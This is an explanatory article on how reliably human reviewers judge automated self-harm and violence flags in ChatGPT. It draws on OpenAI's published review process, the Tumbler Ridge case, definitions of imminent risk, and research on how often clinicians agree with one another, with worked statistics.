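# How Reliable Are Human Reviewers as the Final Check on AI Risk Flags?

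## How an automated flag reaches a human reviewer

Some people tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or a wish to hurt somebody. AI companies run automated systems that look for such conversations and raise a risk flag, a signal that the user or others may be in serious danger. A human reviewer then examines the case and decides whether to dismiss it or escalate it. Escalating a case means passing it on for action outside the conversation, such as alerting a parent or the police.

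Human reviewers are there to catch the automated system's mistakes, so a lot depends on how well they judge risk. The same question has long mattered in medicine, where researchers have tested how well psychiatrists, emergency doctors and crisis-line counselors judge whether someone is in immediate danger. Much less is public about the people who make these decisions for AI companies, though OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published the steps in its review process.

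### The steps in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) described human review of conversations in which users planned to harm others. A small team read those conversations and could ban accounts or report imminent threats to the police. At that time, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

Five weeks later, OpenAI introduced self-harm alerts for parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), an automated system detects possible signs that a teen is thinking about self-harm, and a "small team of specially trained people" then reviews the situation. If the team finds signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. The company accepted that some alerts would be false and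 wrote that it preferred this to staying silent.

OpenAI has since widened the alerts twice. In July 2026 it added alerts for bans of linked teens' accounts over violent activity, an update that also appears in the Swedish edition of its launch post, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025). In August it added alerts for eating disorders, which it announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, trained reviewers evaluate self-harm and eating concerns before any alert goes out, but the review of account bans "may differ".

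Adults got their own version in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that works like this:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the role.
2. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to reach out first.
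3. A small trained team reviews the situation.
4. If the reviewers decide that the conversation may indicate a serious safety concern, the contact receives a short message with the general reason and a request to check in.

OpenAI promises that a trained person reviews every notification before it goes out, and it aims to finish each review in under an hour. Reviewers can stop a false alarm, but they can't catch a case the detector missed, because they only see the conversations it flags.

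The two features also seem to use different thresholds. For parents, the announced threshold was "signs of acute distress", whereas for trusted contacts a conversation only has to suggest that there *may* be a serious concern. These could be two phrasings of one internal rule or two different rules, and a reviewer applying the trusted-contact wording would presumably escalate more conversations.

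The parent or contact can't check the reviewer's judgment, because neither kind of alert includes any of the conversation and OpenAI tells parents that its support staff cannot provide a transcript. This protects the user's privacy, but it also makes the reviewer the last person in the chain who sees the evidence.

### Who the reviewers are and what they see

When the parental alerts launched, *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (The Star, 2025) noted that OpenAI had not specified who the specially trained people were. OpenAI's later announcements and help pages repeat the phrase without adding job titles or qualifications. OpenAI says clinicians, including a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, helped design Trusted Contact, but it does not claim that these physicians read flagged conversations.

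OpenAI's job adverts give some indirect evidence. A *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* joins a team that covers urgent safety cases around the clock in rotating shifts. The company wants five or more years of experience in fields such as content moderation, investigations or fraud, offers $189,000 to $210,000 a year, and does not list a clinical license among the qualifications. The analysts also conduct quality reviews to make decisions more consistent across teams. The *Safety Response Operations Lead* heads a regional team and is responsible for its targets on quality, response time and how fully staff hours are used. The *Program Manager, Critical Harm Operations* works on review standards and quality systems and coordinates with outside vendors.

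None of the three job adverts links these teams to the self-harm alerts, so the adverts are weak evidence about who reads a suicidal teenager's messages. They do suggest that OpenAI sees urgent safety review as work for experienced moderators rather than clinicians, and that it measures both the speed and the quality of reviews.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post mainly about violence, gives the most detailed description of what reviewers see. OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behavior over time. They train on the company's policies and protocols and work in secure systems with limited access to user information. A reviewer can find a violation or a risk of violence, escalate the case for more detailed review, or dismiss it as low risk. Cases that look serious go to a deeper investigation with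 structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

The first person to review a flag does not always make the final decision, at least for flags about violence. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reported that about a dozen employees discussed a user with violent chat logs, and that management decided against referring her to police months before she became the prime suspect in a school shooting. Lawsuits covered by Bond (2026) in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* allege that executives overruled the safety team, which OpenAI disputes.

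It's unclear how much of this applies to self-harm. A reviewer who can read weeks of earlier conversations has a very different task from one who sees a single exchange. With Trusted Contact, the user learns of a possible alert before the review and may respond by taking back what they wrote. OpenAI has not explained whether reviewers see that response or how they should weigh it.

OpenAI's descriptions of the alerts omit the size of the review team, the languages it reads, the number of flags it handles, the share it escalates, and how often two reviewers reach the same decision on the same conversation. In August 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed two more unknowns: how long alerts take to reach parents, and how often the system fails to send one that it should. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American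 nonprofit that rates technology for families.

### What an outside test could and couldn't find

The Youth AI Safety Institute then ran its own test, with adults posing as teenagers on accounts linked to a "parent". Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, reports that more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts, although the testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026), the institute's own account of the test, reports four alerts in total. Some of the conversations that triggered no alert lasted up to an hour.

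OpenAI disputed the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). (The count of two in the headline probably refers to a smaller part of the testing.) The company also disclosed after the test that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. That delay could explain many of the missing alerts on new accounts, though Fowler reported failures well after that period.

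The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history and not on the severity of what a teen writes. This may be right, but the results could also arise because an account with weeks of sensitive conversations has had many more chances to set off an alert than one with a single hour-long chat. To test which explanation is correct, a tester would need to keep the number of worrying messages the same and vary only the age of the account.

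A bigger limitation for judging reviewers is that the test showed only whether an alert reached the parent. When no alert arrives, either the detector raised no flag or a reviewer read the conversation and dismissed it. These failures need different fixes, but the missing alert doesn't show which one occurred. Trusted Contact would be easier to test because, according to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user always gets a message when a conversation goes to human review. If a tester got that message but their contact heard nothing, that would be some evidence that a reviewer had decided not to alert the contact.

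### How often a flag is right

Even a good detector will send reviewers mostly false alarms, because few chatbot conversations involve serious danger. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations and 1,000 of them warrant action. The *base rate*, the share of examined cases that are truly dangerous, is then 0.1%.

Two numbers describe the detector. Its *sensitivity* is the share of truly dangerous cases that it catches. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless cases that it correctly passes over. Give it a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which sounds impressive. It flags 900 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations and misses 100. But there are 999,000 harmless conversations, and it wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,990. The reviewers' queue therefore holds 10,890 cases, and only 900 of them, 8.3%, are truly dangerous. That last figure is the *positive predictive value*, the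 share of flagged (or escalated) cases that are truly dangerous. In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $p$,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

A reviewer with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on the flagged cases would escalate 720 of the 900 dangerous ones and 999 of the 9,990 harmless ones.

| Stage | Truly dangerous | Harmless | Share truly dangerous |
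| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Escalated by the reviewer | 720 | 999 | 42% |

The reviewer reduces the number of false alerts the service sends from nearly 10,000 to about 1,000, but also dismisses 180 dangerous cases that the detector caught. Another 100 never reached the reviewer, so the whole chain misses 280 of the 1,000 dangerous cases.

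Those 180 mistakes would be hard for the review team to notice, because about 98% of the reviewer's 9,171 dismissals are correct. A manager who spot-checked 50 dismissals would expect to find one error. At five minutes a case, the queue also takes about 900 hours to read.

If a company tells reviewers to escalate more readily, they will miss fewer dangerous cases but raise more false alerts. For example, if sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%, the reviewer catches 810 dangerous cases instead of 720, but false alerts double to 1,998 and only 29% of escalations are correct. OpenAI's stated preference for alerting a parent over staying silent suggests that it favors escalation, though the company hasn't published how strongly.

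The base rate in the example is probably too high. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week. That would be 1.5 million people at the billion weekly users OpenAI claimed in September 2026. But most users have many conversations, and not everyone who expresses suicidal intent needs an alert sent to their family that day. The rate is also much lower when counted by message instead of by user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of weekly users but only 0.01% of messages.

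If 100 of the million conversations warranted action, with the same detector and the original reviewer, fewer than 1% of flags would be right. Of the flags the reviewer upheld, about 7% would be right. These percentages are lower only because there are fewer real cases to find.

### Disagreement, error, bias and drift

The example gives the reviewer fixed figures of 80% and 90%, as if they applied to all reviewers. In practice, performance varies between reviewers and for the same reviewer over time, and a single pair of figures can hide several separate problems.

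Reviewers can disagree about which cases are dangerous. Two reviewers could each catch 720 of the 900 dangerous cases but have as few as 540 in common. Whether the other 360 were caught would then depend on who was on shift. Researchers measure this as inter-rater agreement, which is how consistently different people judge the same case. Intra-rater agreement is how consistently one person judges the same case twice.

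Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. Two reviewers who both dismiss every conversation that contains a joke will agree on those conversations and miss the same dangerous ones. Accuracy is how closely judgments match the truth, and measuring it requires knowing which cases really were dangerous.

An acceptable average can also hide bias, which is error that leans consistently in one direction for some kinds of cases or reviewers. Suppose 600 of the 900 dangerous conversations come from adults and 300 from teenagers. A reviewer who catches 90% of the adults' conversations and 60% of the teenagers' still catches 720, or 80% overall. Automated flags can also bias reviewers toward judging conversations dangerous, because everything in their queue is already marked that way and people tend to follow a machine's output even when other evidence should overrule it (automation bias).

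Finally, the standard a reviewer or team applies can drift over time. After reading thousands of false alarms, a reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous cases in January might catch 70% by June under the same written rules. If the whole team drifts together, its members will still agree with each other, so measuring agreement alone won't reveal the change.

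## What counts as imminent risk

Reviewers need a rule for which flagged conversations to escalate. Most such rules depend on whether the danger is *imminent*, meaning close enough in time to call for action now. Clinicians, crisis lines, lawmakers and AI companies all use this concept, but they require different evidence of imminence and rarely give a numerical time limit.

### Warning signs and risk factors

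Clinicians distinguish long-term risk factors from warning signs. A risk factor, such as a past suicide attempt, raises the chance of suicide over months or years. In 2003 a panel of suicide prevention experts defined a warning sign as something that points to heightened risk within minutes, hours or days. Its list included talk of suicide, hopelessness, anger and increasing use of alcohol or drugs. The panel called the list preliminary because it had little research on such short periods.

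Later research supports parts of it. Researchers interviewed 349 people in American hospitals, usually within days of a suicide attempt, and compared the six hours before the attempt with the same six hours one day earlier. In the later period, people were more likely to have talked or written about suicide, put their affairs in order, drunk alcohol or gone through something painful with another person, such as a breakup. Each person served as their own comparison, so lasting traits such as age or diagnosis can't explain the differences. But everyone in the study had attempted suicide, so a reviewer can't use the results to estimate how many people show the same signs and never make an attempt.

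*Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* covers about 269,000 risk evaluations of American veterans, very few of which preceded a suicide. Veterans who had made direct preparations for suicide died by suicide at 4.5 times the rate of other veterans over the next 30 days, and at 2.9 times the rate over the next year. Veterans with a past attempt died by suicide at 1.4 times the rate of those without one over the year, but with no detectable increase in the first 30 days. These results roughly fit the distinction between warning signs and risk factors, although the 30-day estimates are rough because only 144 evaluations preceded a suicide within that period.

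In the same data, even a good warning sign predicted suicide poorly. Clinicians recorded direct preparations in 10,928 evaluations, and 23 of those preceded a suicide within 30 days, or about 1 in 475. Treatment after the evaluation may have prevented some deaths, and the count leaves out attempts that people survived. Even so, a reviewer who sees such a sign can conclude only that the risk is higher than usual, not that suicide is likely within 30 days.

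### Three written rules

The 988 Lifeline is a network of more than 200 American crisis centers that people can call, text or message online. Its *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024) Supplemental Guide* defines risk as imminent if the counselor believes there is a "close temporal connection" between the person's current state and actions that could lead to suicide. The person must be likely to seriously harm or kill themselves "in the very near future" if nobody intervenes. Counselors may find imminent risk if the person is able to act and states both a desire and an intent to die, or if somebody else reports such a statement. The guide treats an attempt already in progress as a separate category.

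Counselors have to ask everyone whether they have had thoughts of suicide in the past few days and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. Those questions cover definite periods, but the "very near future" has no defined length. The guide also words the test in two ways. The glossary refers to a close connection in time between the person's current risk and dangerous actions, while the form that supervisors use to review emergency interventions refers to one between the person's intent and their *capability*. A counselor using the glossary would ask how soon the person is likely to act, while a supervisor using the form might ask how soon the person could. Under 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), a finding of imminent risk can lead to an emergency response without the person's consent, but only as a last resort.

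American states word their legal tests for involuntary commitment differently. In Washington State, whether harm is imminent mainly determines how much checking must happen before the state holds someone against their will. The statute defines harm as imminent if it is likely to occur "at any moment or near at hand". A crisis responder must find a substantial risk of physical harm that results from a behavioral health disorder, based on threats or attempts to harm oneself, or on behavior that has harmed others or put them in reasonable fear of harm. The responder can have the person detained for up to 120 hours without first going to court if the harm is imminent, but normally needs a court order if it is likely but not imminent.

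In April 2026 OpenAI said that it contacts the police if a user's chats point to an "imminent and credible risk" that the user will hurt somebody else. The user does not have to mention a target, a means or a time. OpenAI has not published how soon the harm must be expected for the risk to count as imminent.

| Test | Evidence it requires | Period | What may follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical warning signs | Recent changes, such as suicidal talk or preparations | Minutes, hours or days | A decision about care |
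| 988 Lifeline | Desire and intent to die, and the capability to act | "Very near future" | Emergency services, without consent only as a last resort |
| Washington State emergency detention | Threats, attempts or harmful behavior, linked to a behavioral health disorder | "At any moment or near at hand" | Detention for up to 120 hours |
| OpenAI police referral | Conversations that indicate a credible risk to others | "Imminent", with no stated period | A report to the police |

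Only the clinical definition names units of time, but "minutes" and "days" call for very different responses. The people who apply these rules also get their evidence in different ways. A Lifeline counselor can ask the person directly about intent, and a crisis responder in Washington can interview the person and judge whether an informant is credible. OpenAI has described no step in which a reviewer questions the user. If a conversation doesn't show whether someone intends to act tonight, the reviewer has to guess or leave the question open.

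### Can anyone measure imminence?

A common objection is that imminence is a legal concept, needed to decide when the state may override a person's wishes, and that it corresponds to nothing a clinician can measure. The psychiatrist Robert Simon made a version of this argument in 2006, writing that the word "imminent" "casts a spell of certitude where none exists". Suicide risk changes from minute to minute and day to day, Simon wrote, so any prediction of imminent suicide is illusory.

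Drapeau, who directs research at Vibrant Emotional Health, the organization that runs 988, quoted Simon with some sympathy in *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (2024). He wrote that the Lifeline's definition may lack precision, that its "very short time frame" needs clarifying, and that different counselors may assess the same situation differently. He also found no research on whether desire, intent and capability, the three factors in the definition, improve predictions of short-term risk in Lifeline calls. An earlier paper on the Lifeline's policy, *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), had also acknowledged that decisions about people at imminent risk had little empirical basis.

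Some suicide attempts also appear to happen with almost no warning. In an Austrian study of 82 patients interviewed within three days of an attempt, nearly half reported ten minutes or less between first thinking of that attempt and acting on it. For someone like this, a reasonable judgment made an hour earlier could still be useless. A company would also struggle to intervene in time, even if it met OpenAI's target of reviewing each Trusted Contact case in under an hour.

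The usual reply is that services need a rule for acting whether or not anyone can predict suicide. The Lifeline's history supports this. In 2003 and 2004, before it had guidelines on imminent risk, researchers monitored calls to American crisis centers and found 33 in which a suicide attempt was under way. As Drapeau recounts, the centers sent emergency services in only six. In eight others the callers changed their minds, and in ten the counselors started no rescue. Counselors were still making decisions without a rule, and many of those decisions looked far too passive. These results led to the guidelines.

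This reply is a convincing case for having a rule, but not for the Lifeline's wording, which is partly circular. The risk must create an obligation to take urgent action, yet counselors need the definition to know when they have that obligation. A rule is easier to apply if it refers to things a reviewer can check, such as whether the person has stated an intent to die or has taken steps to prepare. Two reviewers can compare notes on those facts, but not on whether next Tuesday counts as the very near future.

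Some services have a working definition of imminent risk, while elsewhere the meaning varies between staff members. The crisis chat service studied in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* counted a chat as imminent if a suicide attempt seemed highly probable within hours to days. A volunteer identified such chats as they happened, then decided with a licensed supervisor whether to escalate. Helpline staff interviewed for *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People* had no firm consensus on what "imminent" meant, so they described their own definitions. Most looked for a suicide plan with a specific timeframe, but they disagreed about how to treat self-harm, which some services would not count as an immediate risk of suicide.

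### What moves clinicians' ratings

If the definitions are this loose, clinicians presumably fill the gaps with their own sense of what matters. To find out what that is, researchers gave three vignettes (short written cases) to a national sample of 75 psychiatric crisis clinicians and varied nine features related to suicide risk. The clinicians rated each hypothetical patient's imminent risk and chose a level of care.

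Ratings of imminent risk depended on whether the patient

- intended to die or had a suicide plan
- had a desire to die
- had attempted suicide before
- felt hopeless, or felt like a burden to others.

Passive suicidal ideation, which the researchers defined as a combination of hopelessness, burdensomeness, desire to die and loss of pleasure, also had a significant effect. Depression did not, and neither did loss of pleasure by itself.

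This is partly encouraging, because people often don't say they are suicidal, and these clinicians responded to less direct signs such as hopelessness as well as to explicit plans. A reviewer who escalated only explicit statements would use a narrower standard than experienced crisis clinicians do.

The role of past attempts is more puzzling. The clinicians treated a previous attempt as a sign of *imminent* risk, but in the veterans' data it was linked to suicide over a year and not over 30 days. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the veterans' study counted only deaths, and veterans with a known history may have received closer care. But clinicians rating imminent risk may be partly rating overall risk, and may separate the two less than the rules assume.

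The clinicians also weighed some features differently when rating risk than when choosing a level of care. The level of care they chose was associated with a plan, a desire to die, hopelessness and passive ideation. Intent to die and past attempts affected the risk ratings but were not among the features associated with level of care. A company that asks reviewers how imminent a danger is might therefore get a somewhat different answer from one that asks what should happen next.

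This small study used experienced clinicians and invented patients, and its design did not let the researchers compare every feature with every other. It measured what persuaded the clinicians, not whether they were right.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

The best-documented decision under OpenAI's police-referral test concerns a user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to the police.

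OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence that, based on what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

On February 10, 2026, the user killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account and reported it to the police. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted police to the banned account.

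OpenAI has confirmed the flag, the review, the ban, the lack of a referral and the second account. The debate among about a dozen employees is less certain. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that some of them urged senior managers to contact the police, but no court has tested that account.

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, and thirty more complaints followed on September 2. According to Bond, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved and denied that public relations played any part. The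 statement Bond quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended alerting the RCMP.

British Columbia announced in July that it would sue, and on September 21 it said it had filed in California. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, the province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that company leaders refused. The province also argues in its filing that one call to the RCMP could have prevented the killings. Weichel notes that none of the allegations have been proven.

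OpenAI's legal defense has mostly concerned where the cases belong and what the law requires. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September, arguing that British Columbia was the proper place for a trial. In November it asked the judge to throw out all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. McIntyre (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. If the judge accepts that argument, the cases could end without anyone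 establishing what the reviewers recommended.

More of the evidence should become public soon. On December 3 the judge ordered that the chat logs be released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to provide documents for an investigation, but OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

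### What OpenAI changed

By the time O'Leary wrote her letter, sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI had revised its criteria. It had consulted outside experts and made the test more flexible, to cover users who might be about to commit violence even if they hadn't discussed the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

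In June 2025 the company required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to its spokeswoman. In April 2026 it still required an imminent and credible risk, but the evidence that could satisfy this standard had changed. O'Leary described what was missing in June as imminent *planning*, which is much narrower than imminent risk, because a user might be about to commit violence and never type out a plan. If reviewers in 2025 were looking for a plan with a target and a date, they were applying a stricter test than the published wording appears to require.

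O'Leary dated the consultation with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have loosened its criteria before the attack. Her letter does not mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had already banned. The most practical lesson of the case may be that a new threshold helps only with new flags unless someone reviews the old ones again.

### Reviewers, threshold or managers

If the plaintiffs are right, the first people to judge the case saw the danger and the failure came later. The Wall Street Journal's account, in which some employees wanted to call the police, supports this. But it also implies that others did not, and about a dozen people discussed the case, which suggests that the decision was not obvious.

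The plaintiffs allege that the investigators found a credible threat, but the company's rule required a threat to be both credible and imminent. On that account, the investigators could have been right that the threat was real, and the managers right that nothing in the conversations showed it was about to happen. Both groups would then have done their jobs, and the rule would have produced the wrong result.

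OpenAI's admission that it would refer the same account today is the best evidence against the threshold, because the facts are the same and only the rule has changed. But the admission calls for some caution, because the company wrote it after the deaths, to ministers who were demanding action, and an outdated rule is easier for it to admit than a manager who ignored a warning. The new criteria would not stop a manager from ignoring a warning either. They are more flexible, so they leave more to judgment and give more power to whoever makes the final decision.

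The chat logs should show what the user wrote, but not how the decision was made. Establishing that would require the reviewers' written assessments, the criteria in force that June, and the name of the person who decided. Based on what is public so far, the threshold looks like at least part of the cause. The charge against the managers is plausible but unproven, and the evidence against the reviewers is the weakest.

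The June decision also looks easier in hindsight than it was. People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, and here they also know more than the reviewers did. Two Mother Jones articles this fall described disturbing exchanges between the user and ChatGPT, but the Canadian Press summary of the articles doesn't say when those exchanges took place. Anything she typed into the second account came after the review.

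The killings also don't prove that the danger was imminent in June 2025. They happened eight months later, which is too long for any of the definitions above. She may already have had a plan in June, or she may have formed one that winter. If she formed it in the winter, the finding that harm was not imminent was literally correct, and the mistake was to make the decision about telling anyone depend entirely on imminence.

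Data on users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone would also help. Suppose 500 users wrote such things and one of them later killed people. A rule loose enough to report her to the police might also have reported the other 499, who were writing fiction, venting or frightened by their own thoughts. That could still be the right policy, given what was at stake, but nobody can judge it from the one case that ended in a massacre. A fairer test would give reviewers the June conversations mixed with others that led to no violence, without telling them which were which.

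## Whether clinicians agree about the same patient

When researchers show many clinicians the same patient, the clinicians often disagree, especially if the patient's risk is neither clearly low nor clearly extreme. How much they appear to disagree depends partly on how researchers measure it.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two people agree. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 flagged conversations:

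| | Second reviewer escalates | Second reviewer dismisses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer escalates | 5 | 5 |
| First reviewer dismisses | 5 | 85 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 cases, but they each escalate only 10, so they would agree on most cases even if neither read the conversations. If each picked those 10 at random, they would both escalate a given case 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both dismiss it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which adds up to 82% agreement by chance.

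*Kappa* is the share of the remaining room for agreement, above chance, that the reviewers actually achieve. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

The kappa is 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 15 of these conversations, at least one reviewer wants to escalate, but both do in only 5. In the other 10, whether anyone gets an alert depends on which reviewer opens the case.

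Raw agreement becomes more misleading as escalations become rarer. If each reviewer escalated 1 case in 100, they would agree on about 98% of cases by chance alone. If the second reviewer in the example dismissed all 100 cases unread, the two would still agree on 90 of them, but kappa would fall to 0.

Kappa can be low when an outcome is rare, even if reviewers agree on most cases. Suppose two other reviewers also agree on 90 cases out of 100, but they agree to escalate 45 and to dismiss 45. Their kappa is 0.80, although they disagree on ten cases, just as the first pair did. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. De Beuf, de Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, avoided it in part of their study of a youth risk tool by using Kilem Gwet's coefficient, which assumes much less agreement by chance when one answer is much more common.

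For the first pair of reviewers, Gwet's coefficient (AC1) is 0.88, twice the kappa. But AC1 would be 0.89 if the second reviewer dismissed everything unread. A company could therefore report an excellent AC1 for a team in which one person never escalates anything. When escalations are rare, it is safest to publish the table of counts.

Two other measures appear often in this research. *Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

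$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

In the first example alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. The two measures differ mainly in the data they can handle. The basic kappa compares two people who have both judged every case, whereas alpha can handle any number of people, cases that some of them skipped, and ordered answers such as low, moderate and high. Alpha would therefore suit a review team whose members read different but overlapping sets of cases.

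The *intraclass correlation*, used for numerical scores, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It therefore depends on which cases are chosen. If raters' scores for each case have a variance of 1 and the cases themselves have a variance of 9, the intraclass correlation is 9/10, or 0.9. If the raters' variance stays at 1 but the cases are more similar, also with a variance of 1, it drops to 0.5.

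### Clinicians reading the same written case

The most direct test of risk ratings is *Reliability of Suicide Risk Estimates* (Kolochowski, Kreckeler and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 24 vignettes to 256 psychotherapists and psychology students, who rated each patient's suicide risk as low, moderate, severe or extreme without any guide. Two weeks later, the researchers asked them to rate the vignettes again.

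| | Agreement with others (AC1) | Agreement with own earlier rating (AC1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychotherapists | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Students | 0.35 | 0.47 |

If the ratings were spread evenly over the four levels, two psychotherapists would have chosen different levels about 42% of the time, and one psychotherapist would have departed from their own earlier rating about 31% of the time. Much of the disagreement between therapists therefore seems to come from each therapist's own inconsistency. A company that trained all its reviewers to apply one standard would still have this inconsistency.

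Agreement was highest for vignettes that showed low or extreme risk. The students may be the better comparison for AI companies whose reviewers have no clinical training. The repeat ratings may not represent all participants, because only about 56% completed the follow-up and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

Other vignette studies also found wide variation. In *Exploring Uniformity of Clinical Judgment*, Sequeira, Strudwick and colleagues (2022) asked 79 Canadian doctors, nurses and nurse practitioners to estimate the suicide risk of three patients described in vignettes. The median estimates were 90%, 50% and 53%, and answers varied least for the high-risk patient. Nurses were more likely than others to admit the first patient to a psychiatric ward, and clinicians with long experience in mental health were less likely to admit the second. But each association appeared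 in only one of the three vignettes, so neither is a dependable guide to which clinicians are more cautious.

Berman, Stark and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Patient and Therapist Factors on Suicide Risk Assessment*, found similar variation among 333 clinicians. Their ratings of the same patient varied partly with the clinician's own religiosity and relationship status.

### Clinicians interviewing the same patient

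Vignettes give every clinician the same facts, but in practice clinicians have to find the facts themselves. The experiment in *Suicide Risk Assessments* (Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2015) included this step. In it, 34 experienced social workers and 37 final-year master's students in social work each interviewed two standardized patients, actors trained to present the same case every time, for 15 minutes each. The actors played "Karolina", an adolescent or young adult in a sudden crisis, and "Margaret", a depressed middle-aged woman with a violent partner.

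After each interview, participants decided whether the patient needed to go to hospital because of an imminent risk of suicide. 30% said yes for Karolina and 63% for Margaret. Two participants picked at random would have agreed about 57% of the time on Karolina and 53% on Margaret, barely better than coin tosses. Kappa across the two patients is about 0.1. Two patients are far too few for a precise estimate, and including a more obvious case would have raised kappa.

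Participants who wanted to hospitalize Karolina were not significantly more likely to want to hospitalize Margaret, so the results do not support the idea that the split came from some participants being more cautious in general than others. If this pattern holds more widely, a company could not fix disagreement just by finding its strict and lenient reviewers and moving them toward the middle, because the same person might be strict about one kind of case and lenient about another.

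The researchers did find some personal influences:

- **Age.** Younger participants were less likely to hospitalize Karolina, who was closer to their own age. Age explained about 8% of the variation in that decision, after the researchers accounted for scores on a suicide scale. It had no detectable effect for Margaret.
- **Trauma symptoms.** About a third of participants had high or severe levels of post-traumatic stress symptoms. Participants with more symptoms tended to give the patients lower scores on standard suicide scales, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.32. They were not detectably less likely to recommend hospital.

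Burnout and current stress were not significantly associated with the scale scores, and having lost a patient to suicide was not significantly associated with the hospital decision. The trauma result needs replication because the researchers tested many associations in a small sample, although they had found a similar result earlier among child welfare workers. If it holds, it would matter for AI companies, whose reviewers read distressing conversations all day. The symptoms this work causes might lead reviewers to rate danger lower.

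*Suicide Risk Assessment* (Regehr, Bogo and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper on the same 71 people, found that participants who recommended hospital and those who did not were equally confident. A manager who heard from only one of them could not have told from that person's confidence that others disagreed, and so would have had no reason to ask for a second opinion.

Some of the disagreement may have come from differences in the interviews rather than in the participants' judgment. The actors gave consistent answers, but only to the questions participants asked, so a participant who didn't ask about a plan might not have heard of one. Reviewers who read a finished conversation don't have this problem if they all read the same amount of it.

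### Treating clinicians and structured interviews

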